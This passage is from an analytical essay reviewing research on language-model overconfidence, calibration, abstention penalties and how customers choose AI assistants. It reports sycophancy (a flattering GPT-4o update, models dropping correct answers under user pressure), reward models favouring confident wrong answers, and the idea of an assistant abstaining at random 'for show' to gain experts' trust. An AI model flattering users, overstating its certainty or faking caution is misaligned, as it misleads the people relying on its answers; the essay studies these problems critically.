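The penalty doesn't reward a model for saying how sure it is. With a threshold of 75%, a model scores best by answering whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and a reader can't tell the two answers apart. The Brier score would distinguish them, but only if the model gave a probability. The proposed rule would therefore reduce confident errors without making the remaining answers any more informative about their reliability. It is also unclear whether customers would accept more abstentions.

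### Changing the reward during training

Developers can also use such rules as the reward in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes the same three-way scoring, with a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 99%.

A model trained this way may still abstain on the wrong questions. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model learned to solve school maths problems under this kind of reward. Below a threshold penalty, it kept answering. With a penalty 25% above the threshold, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, and on 1% of the rest. At four times the threshold, answering scores better than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above about 90%, but the model abstained even on problems it had always solved.

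Rewards can improve stated confidence more directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on the same small models. Rewarding only correct answers left the models overconfident, which makes sense because that reward ignores stated confidence. Rewards based on the Brier score generally made them well calibrated.

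Models have some internal signal of their own uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained in the second. In one model, Gemma 3, artificially raising the internal confidence signal made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more. But a fifth model, Llama 3.1, abstained on only 4% of questions, although the researchers told it that it was better to be safe than sorry.

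### How overconfident models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, asking them to state their confidence as a number. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their average accuracy was 79%.

This nine-point gap depends heavily on the questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and an age they had already reached, then asked it to predict their age at death and estimate the probability that the prediction was correct to within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables.

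| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It can arise even when people aren't trying to impress anyone. If their confidence is a noisy guide to their accuracy, it changes too little as questions get harder or easier.

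Overconfidence also varied with the type of model. On the life expectancy questions, five of the models were marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and they scored 54.2%. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Overconfidence therefore varies among language models, and results for older ones may overstate it.

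The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on unfamiliar problems. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated reasoning questions that five models were unlikely to have seen in training. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. People who tried a sample of the questions got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right.

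When GPT-4o and o1 expressed less confidence, their accuracy fell much more than their confidence did, by about 25 percentage points for every ten-point drop. These models were right 80% to 86% of the time when they claimed to be completely sure, so a claim of 90% confidence would have meant an accuracy of only about 55% to 61%. People were also too confident when completely sure, but they were slightly underconfident when they thought they were guessing.

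People can also revise their estimate of their own performance after a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study that compared people with four chatbots on tasks such as trivia and identifying sketches. Both were usually overconfident beforehand. Trent Cash, who led the study, said that people who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots didn't adjust like this, and if anything became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14 right.

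If a chatbot can't judge how well it has just done, its developer has to measure the errors and correct for them in training. The study took two years and used several versions of each chatbot, so the problem was not limited to one release. Newer models may be better at judging their own performance.

### Doubts that models leave out

Most users never ask a model to rate its confidence as a number, so the wording of its ordinary answers matters more to them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download and run. Each question had a clear version and one that left out essential information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

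The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the clear versions. They hedged in 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Across both versions, about 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64%, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40% of the time.

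Only 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Nearly all the other unhedged wrong answers were plain statements or used mild qualifiers such as "likely". One would expect this pattern if reward models score plain statements highest, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained. The researchers had also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

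### Raters, scoring rules or hard questions?

Some of the overconfidence arises after the first stage of training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and finished versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to each option. The later training, which they call instruction tuning, raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of error.

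Part of the problem is that models rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of a conversation and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was on average about 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's, depending on how they asked. Presenting an assistant's answer as the user's therefore gives a better calibrated estimate without retraining.

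These results don't show how much raters contributed. Instruction tuning can include training on example answers, on preferences and on rewards for correct solutions, so comparing a base model with a finished one measures their combined effect. Leng and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward model but didn't determine how much of its bias came from the people who rated the answers. Michael and colleagues mention users' preference for confident answers only as a possible cause.

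The incentive argument for scoring rules is strong, and experiments on small models show that changing the reward changes calibration. There is less evidence on how much published tests have shaped commercial assistants. Reasoning models complicate the argument, because developers often train them with rewards for correct answers, which should encourage guessing, yet their confidence was better calibrated in Michael and colleagues' study.

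This may be because stating a probability and deciding whether to answer are different skills. The reasoning model o4-mini attempted almost every SimpleQA question and got most of them wrong. Such a model might give a realistic 25% if asked how sure it was, but otherwise state its guess as fact. Studies based on stated probabilities could then miss the overconfidence that ordinary users encounter.

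The difficulty of the questions explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If confidence rises in a straight line between the two rows of the life expectancy table, the models would be calibrated on questions they get right about 66% of the time, and their stated confidence would be only about 73% on questions they get right 79% of the time. Across all six sets of questions, they were right 79% of the time, but their stated confidence was 88%. Something other than average difficulty must have raised their confidence on the other sets, perhaps because models can detect that predicting a death to within a year is hard, but can't detect the flaws in their own solutions to logic puzzles.

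A developer could separate the causes of overconfidence by training several copies of one base model. One copy would learn from ordinary ratings, another from ratings by people who had seen the correct answers, and others from test scores with and without a penalty for errors. The developer would then compare the copies on questions that they got right equally often, asking each for the probability that its answer was right and counting how many wrong answers came with a warning. If ordinary ratings caused most of the overconfidence, it would resemble the human market, where advisers benefit from false certainty because people choose it. If tests without a penalty caused most of it, developers could remove much of it by changing how they score their models, whatever users prefer.

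## Which AI assistants buyers choose and what they can learn about accuracy

Developers could train their assistants to admit doubt more often, but they have little reason to if customers would then leave. In September 2025, the AI researcher Wei Xing responded to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers by arguing that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions.

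A provider could test this prediction by giving a random group of users a version that declines to answer more often and counting how many stop using it. Relevant studies so far have instead measured things like satisfaction with single answers, stated intentions and total traffic.

### Would users leave an assistant that says "I don't know"?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States an AI system's responses to 18 general questions. The system answered every question for some participants and refused to answer two (11%) or four (22%) for others. Half of the answers it gave were true, and half were plausible falsehoods the researchers had prepared.

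Participants' satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 out of 5. They were more satisfied even with false answers, although they rated those as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining the refusal briefly, for example by saying that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction to 1.9 when there were two refusals but made no clear difference when there were four.

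Participants who saw no refusals rated the responses 3.38 on average. If answers kept that rating and refusals got 1.24, an assistant that refused 30% of questions would average about 2.7 (0.7 × 3.38 + 0.3 × 1.24).

Yet the groups did not differ clearly in their overall opinion of the system, which included whether they intended to use it in future. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the refusing systems lower, by about 0.4 points. Annoyance at single refusals may therefore be a poor predictor of whether customers leave.

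The experiment made refusals less useful than they would be in real life. The researchers replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with refusals, so the remaining answers were no more reliable. A good assistant would refuse mainly when it was likely to be wrong, so its users would see fewer errors. But the experiment also made refusals easier to accept, because participants had not chosen the questions and had no rival assistant to turn to.

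Some assistants already decline many hard questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half. Declining more often can reduce wrong answers without reducing accurate ones. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both answered 38.8% of questions accurately, but Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and Llama on only 30.0%. Llama must therefore have declined about 31%, close to Xing's figure.

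Customers still used Claude Sonnet 4 despite its caution. *State of AI* (2026), a traffic study, lists it among the heavily used premium models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to models from many providers. But the test's questions are probably harder than most of what people ask, so customers would have met far fewer refusals. A model can evidently be cautious about difficult facts and still sell, but this doesn't show that it would still sell if it declined 30% of everyday questions.

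Users who get no answer can also ask elsewhere without cancelling anything. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active users said they used at least two assistants, though the respondents were unusually comfortable with technology. A provider may therefore keep a customer even when its assistant declines to answer a question. But someone who often has to ask a second assistant may start asking that one first.

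### What customers pay for

Demand on OpenRouter shifted substantially within a year. Closed models, which only their providers can distribute, accounted for about 80% of traffic between May and September 2025, although they cost several times as much as open ones. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories accounted for only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their use had grown, but the rest of the market had grown faster.

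Customers don't choose models on price alone. *State of AI* compared models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Cheaper models may also be weaker, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of price. The traffic figures also don't show whether customers chose a model for its accuracy, tone, speed or something else.

In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 participants rated unlabelled answers from four leading models, then said how much of a $15 allowance they would pay for access to their favourite. The average bid was $6.70. Karim found no clear evidence that people who thought the prose was better and more original bid more, after controlling for how clear, concise and appropriate they found it.

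This result is only weak evidence that style doesn't affect bids, because people who liked an answer's style also tended to find it clear, and the study could hardly separate the two. A confident manner might also make the whole answer seem better, in which case a comparison like Karim's would miss its effect. The bids were also hypothetical in practice, because Karim did not carry out the purchases.

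### Choosing when quality is hidden

In a "market for lemons", a term from the economist George Akerlof, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they will pay only for average quality. Sellers whose good products cost more to make can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market and average quality falls further. Carefully calibrated assistants could be driven out in the same way if they cost more to develop and buyers can't see the difference.

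Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *When Life Gives You AI*. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a picture showed skin cancer. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for correct decisions and found out immediately whether each one was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A new set of ten replaced the old one after every decision, so nobody could stay with a system that had done well.

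Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's score on an outside accuracy test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. The next table shows how often a participant could expect a correct decision.

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking any system at random | Picking one with a high test score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
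| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. Participants should therefore have used the AI systems only when three were bad or, if they had the scores, when six were bad as well.

Participants who saw no scores adjusted their use of AI in the right direction but far too little, using it too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad. Their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve much over time, even though they saw the result of every decision.

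The test scores did not lead people to use AI more often, but they helped people choose better systems. Out of ten decisions, participants with scores got about 1.2 more right than those without them when three systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were bad. With nine bad systems, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Another group, also facing nine bad systems, saw information that identified the good one with certainty. They got about three more decisions right out of ten than people who saw only names, but still let AI make only 58% of their decisions.

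Buyers can evidently use a simple accuracy score, even when some bad products also score well. But the systems in the simulated market had no tone of voice and gave no reasons. The students in Price and Stone's study saw both their advisers' records and their confidence, and they miscounted the records in the confident adviser's favour. An experiment that added stated confidence to the simulated market could show whether a test score prevents this bias.

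### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Research on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them, has measured preferences more directly. It is only indirect evidence about confidence, because an assistant can confidently disagree with a user or agree hesitantly. The two traits can even conflict, since an assistant that abandons a correct answer when the user objects is being agreeable but no longer sounds sure of what it said.

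Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed one to be objective and two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four got about 54% of ordinary knowledge questions right. On a separate set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a different answer, and the versions then differed greatly:

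| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. One question was whether a four-day working week should be standard. People liked the objective version least. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one, and trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The sycophantic versions did not score clearly higher than the ordinary one.

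These people discussed matters of opinion and never saw how the versions had performed under pressure, so they did not knowingly choose an inaccurate assistant. The objective version may also have seemed cold, since its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails did not clearly differ in quality across versions.

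The objective version was the firmest of the four because it held its position when challenged, but people did not like it best. Confidence may therefore attract users mainly when the assistant is sure of something they already believe or have no opinion about.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) looked at which chatbot people would choose to use again. The study's 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and gifts to strangers. Before many of these decisions, they talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's first inclination, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

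Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a future decision, though this difference was only marginally significant. They preferred the newer of the two underlying models by 5.6 points, so a better model mattered more to them than additional flattery.

The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but it seemed to reduce their errors less. Making users feel certain was therefore not enough to win them over, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the precedent from human advice markets.

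Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's side, but this tendency had not clearly grown since 2024. Companies may already have found the level of favouritism that users like. If the same is true of confidence, competition would make assistants somewhat overconfident, but not increasingly so.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. Users complained and posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. The updated model had done well in small user trials before its release. People can like an answer when they rate it and still object to the assistant after using it for a while.

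Users can easily recognise flattery in a single conversation, so their complaints can get it corrected quickly. They would have to check answers across many conversations to discover that an assistant is right only 70% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure.

### Whether buyers have a usable track record

An AI model can build a track record much faster than a human forecaster because a tester can put a thousand questions to every leading model within days. Buyers therefore have records to consult, but these may not be the ones they need.

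The most familiar tests, including the four that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines, favour models that guess. Some newer tests deduct points for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes one, for products that look up documents before they answer, that deducts four points for each wrong answer.

The prompts in this test did not include the scoring rule, so the results show how readily each product abstains as sold, which is what a customer needs to know. A model that abstains well only when the prompt mentions a penalty would be little help to a user who never mentions one.

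Another approach is to test whether a model is reliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants.

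Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of four questions right will get all four right only 89% of the time. But the stricter score is more useful to buyers because it spreads the best models out between 80.5% and 92.4%. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing a 96% model from a 98% one takes about 900 questions each, more than the test contains, while distinguishing 80.5% from 92.4% takes only about 100 of the test's 136 families.

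Even a perfectly reliable score of this kind wouldn't measure confidence, so a model that gives its rare wrong answers hesitantly would score the same as one that gives them with complete certainty. Scores also depend on what the test covers. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so someone who only asks written questions might rank the models differently.

AI providers release new models so often that by the time buyers read how one performed, its provider may be selling another. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, but they used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade the emails and GPT-6 to polish their paper. The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one if the provider trains both in similar ways, but buyers can't be sure of that.

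*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older versions of openly available models in use alongside newer ones. A firm may keep using an old version because it has already checked that version on its own work and would have to repeat the checks before switching, but the study did not test this explanation.

A firm can get a much better record of an assistant's accuracy by running its own trial than from any public test. An insurer, for example, could give several assistants 500 claims that it has already settled, and ask each for a decision and the probability that the decision is right. Five hundred claims are enough to identify an assistant that states 90% confidence but is right 85% of the time. The trial would also test the exact version the insurer plans to buy, on the kind of case it handles.

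Few individuals have 500 questions with known answers on which to test an assistant. Most people depend on public tests, reputation and their own experience, most of which never shows them whether an answer was right. A firm's trial can also fail if the people running it score something other than accuracy. Brokerage houses, for example, favoured optimistic analysts even though they had complete records of their analysts' errors.

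### When competition between providers helps users

Competition could protect users even if every provider has interests of its own. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove one version of this idea in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their model, a user facing a decision can consult several AI assistants, and each provider has its own preferences about what the user does.

The main assumption is that the providers' biases roughly cancel out. Let u measure how good a decision is for the user, and let U₁, U₂ and so on measure how good it is for each provider. Some combination of the providers' interests must then come close to the user's:

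w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c ≈ u,

where none of the weights w is negative and c is a constant.

One of their examples is a doctor who asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Suppose two drug companies each provide a model. Both companies want the patient to recover, but each also gains 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Both models are therefore biased, but the biases cancel when the companies' interests are averaged, because the average is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor chooses.

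In one version of the model, the user evaluates every assistant and then uses only the one that gives the best results on average. Suppose that assistant serves the user worse than a perfectly loyal one would. Switching to the loyal assistant's behaviour would help the user, so it would also raise the weighted sum of the providers' interests, which means at least one provider would gain. That provider can win the user by making its assistant behave like the loyal one. The market is therefore in equilibrium only when the user does about as well as with a loyal assistant.

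Overconfidence may violate the main assumption. Drug companies want doctors to prescribe different drugs, but AI providers may all gain when people act on an answer without checking it. If so, every provider's utility function U includes the same bonus for unchecked reliance, and so does every weighted combination of these functions. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, which suggests that at least some training errors are biased in the same direction.

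Collina and colleagues checked their assumption on moral judgements, film ratings and opinion polls. In each case, a combination of models came closer to the target views than any single model did, though the target views for the moral judgements came from another AI model rather than people. These results are encouraging for matters of taste and value, where models can err in opposite directions, but they don't show that models' errors about their own reliability would cancel out.

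The model also assumes that users can work out how well each assistant would serve them. Real buyers are still trying to find this out, and for some kinds of advice they never will. A provider that only wants subscriptions will offer whatever qualities users judge assistants by. This helps users who can measure accuracy, but those who judge by tone will get assistants that sound confident.

Finally, the providers in the model commit to how their assistants behave before the user chooses, but real providers can change an assistant after a customer signs up. A business customer can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version, but most individuals have to take whatever the provider currently offers.

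### Code that can be run

Overconfidence should help an assistant least where users can quickly see whether it was right. A programmer who asks for code can run it and see whether it works. If the assistant claims 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, someone who runs 20 pieces of code a day would notice in less than two days. An assistant that sounds sure might attract more users on the first day, but it should soon lose them to a more accurate rival.

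The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies above compares coding assistants that differ only in confidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback made people much less likely to trust an assistant that was always wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on questions with a correct answer, so people may seek AI advice most where they have some chance of checking it. The shift in OpenRouter's traffic shows that customers do switch models when their software can easily call a different one.

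Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study also got immediate feedback but learned little, partly because the systems changed every time. Programmers will learn more if they keep using the same model, and frequent updates make that harder.

Running code reveals only some mistakes. A program may work on the programmer's examples and still contain a security hole that nobody finds for years. Because buyers can't see faults like these when choosing an assistant, they again face a market for lemons. Competition should therefore improve the accuracy of claims such as "this code runs" much more than the accuracy of claims such as "this code is secure".

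### Professional work that experts review

When a lawyer or an analyst reviews an assistant's work, they can catch many errors, but this takes time. An honest signal of doubt is worth money to them because it shortens the review. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 answers and ten are wrong. If it sounds equally sure of all of them, an expert who wants to catch every error has to check all 100. If it marks 20 answers as doubtful and these include eight of the errors, the expert can check only those 20. At five minutes per answer, this saves 400 minutes but misses two errors.

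Experts should therefore favour assistants that flag uncertain answers, provided that those answers are wrong more often. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports what policy researchers thought of an AI research tool that tells users when it can't answer. One said that "I don't know" was already half of the answer they were looking for. Another said that if the tool kept giving that reply, they would use Google instead. These interview comments don't show how common either view is, but the behaviour the second researcher described matches Xing's prediction.

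In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) report a personal finance experiment in which some participants had an AI that advised on every decision and others had one that sometimes abstained. Among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, those with the abstaining AI accepted more of the advice it gave. The researchers attribute this to abstention reducing the effort of repeatedly weighing an AI's advice against one's own judgement.

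These participants rated their own expertise, so they may differ from qualified professionals. The researchers also made the AI abstain at random, and its advice was equally good in both groups, so self-rated experts became more receptive to an AI whose abstentions were unrelated to its reliability. A provider could exploit this by making an assistant abstain occasionally for show, and only experts who keep track of its errors would find out.

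The person who buys an assistant may not be the one who reviews its work. A manager who chooses after a short demonstration may pick a confident product even though the experts who check its output would have preferred another. The prediction that buyers will choose accurate assistants is strongest for firms that let reviewers join the trial and count the errors they find.

### Personal advice

Someone who asks an assistant whether to change careers or end a relationship may wait years for the outcome. Even then, they won't know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Users therefore have no track record that would expose an assistant's overconfidence, and evidence from human advice markets suggests they will judge it by how sure and sympathetic it sounds.

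Wolczynski and colleagues never told their participants whether any advice was right, so their experiment is a fair model of buyers who can't find out either. Participants who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less advice from the AI that sometimes abstained. Most people who seek personal advice are probably more like this group than like those who rated themselves experts. A provider that serves them may lose influence by admitting doubt, even when its advice is just as good.

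The ratings in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions also fit the prediction. Nobody could show that the objective version was right, and people liked it least. People came away less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the ordinary version. That may be a useful result of good advice, but a customer could easily see it as poor service.

Other results suggest that users set some limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less inclined to ask for AI advice on moral questions than on others, and they did not want a more flattering chatbot. But most of their decisions were small, and they reported their preferences right after each conversation, so the findings may not apply to someone who consults the same assistant every night during a divorce.

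An assistant that always has an answer can also change how people judge their own knowledge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions on which they had made sure the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but almost twice as confident.

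When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for and followed the AI's advice less, and they answered more accurately. People can become more careful when mistakes have obvious consequences. Someone who leaves a good job on an assistant's advice may lose far more than these participants did, but nobody marks the decision as wrong, so they may never have a reason to trust the assistant less.
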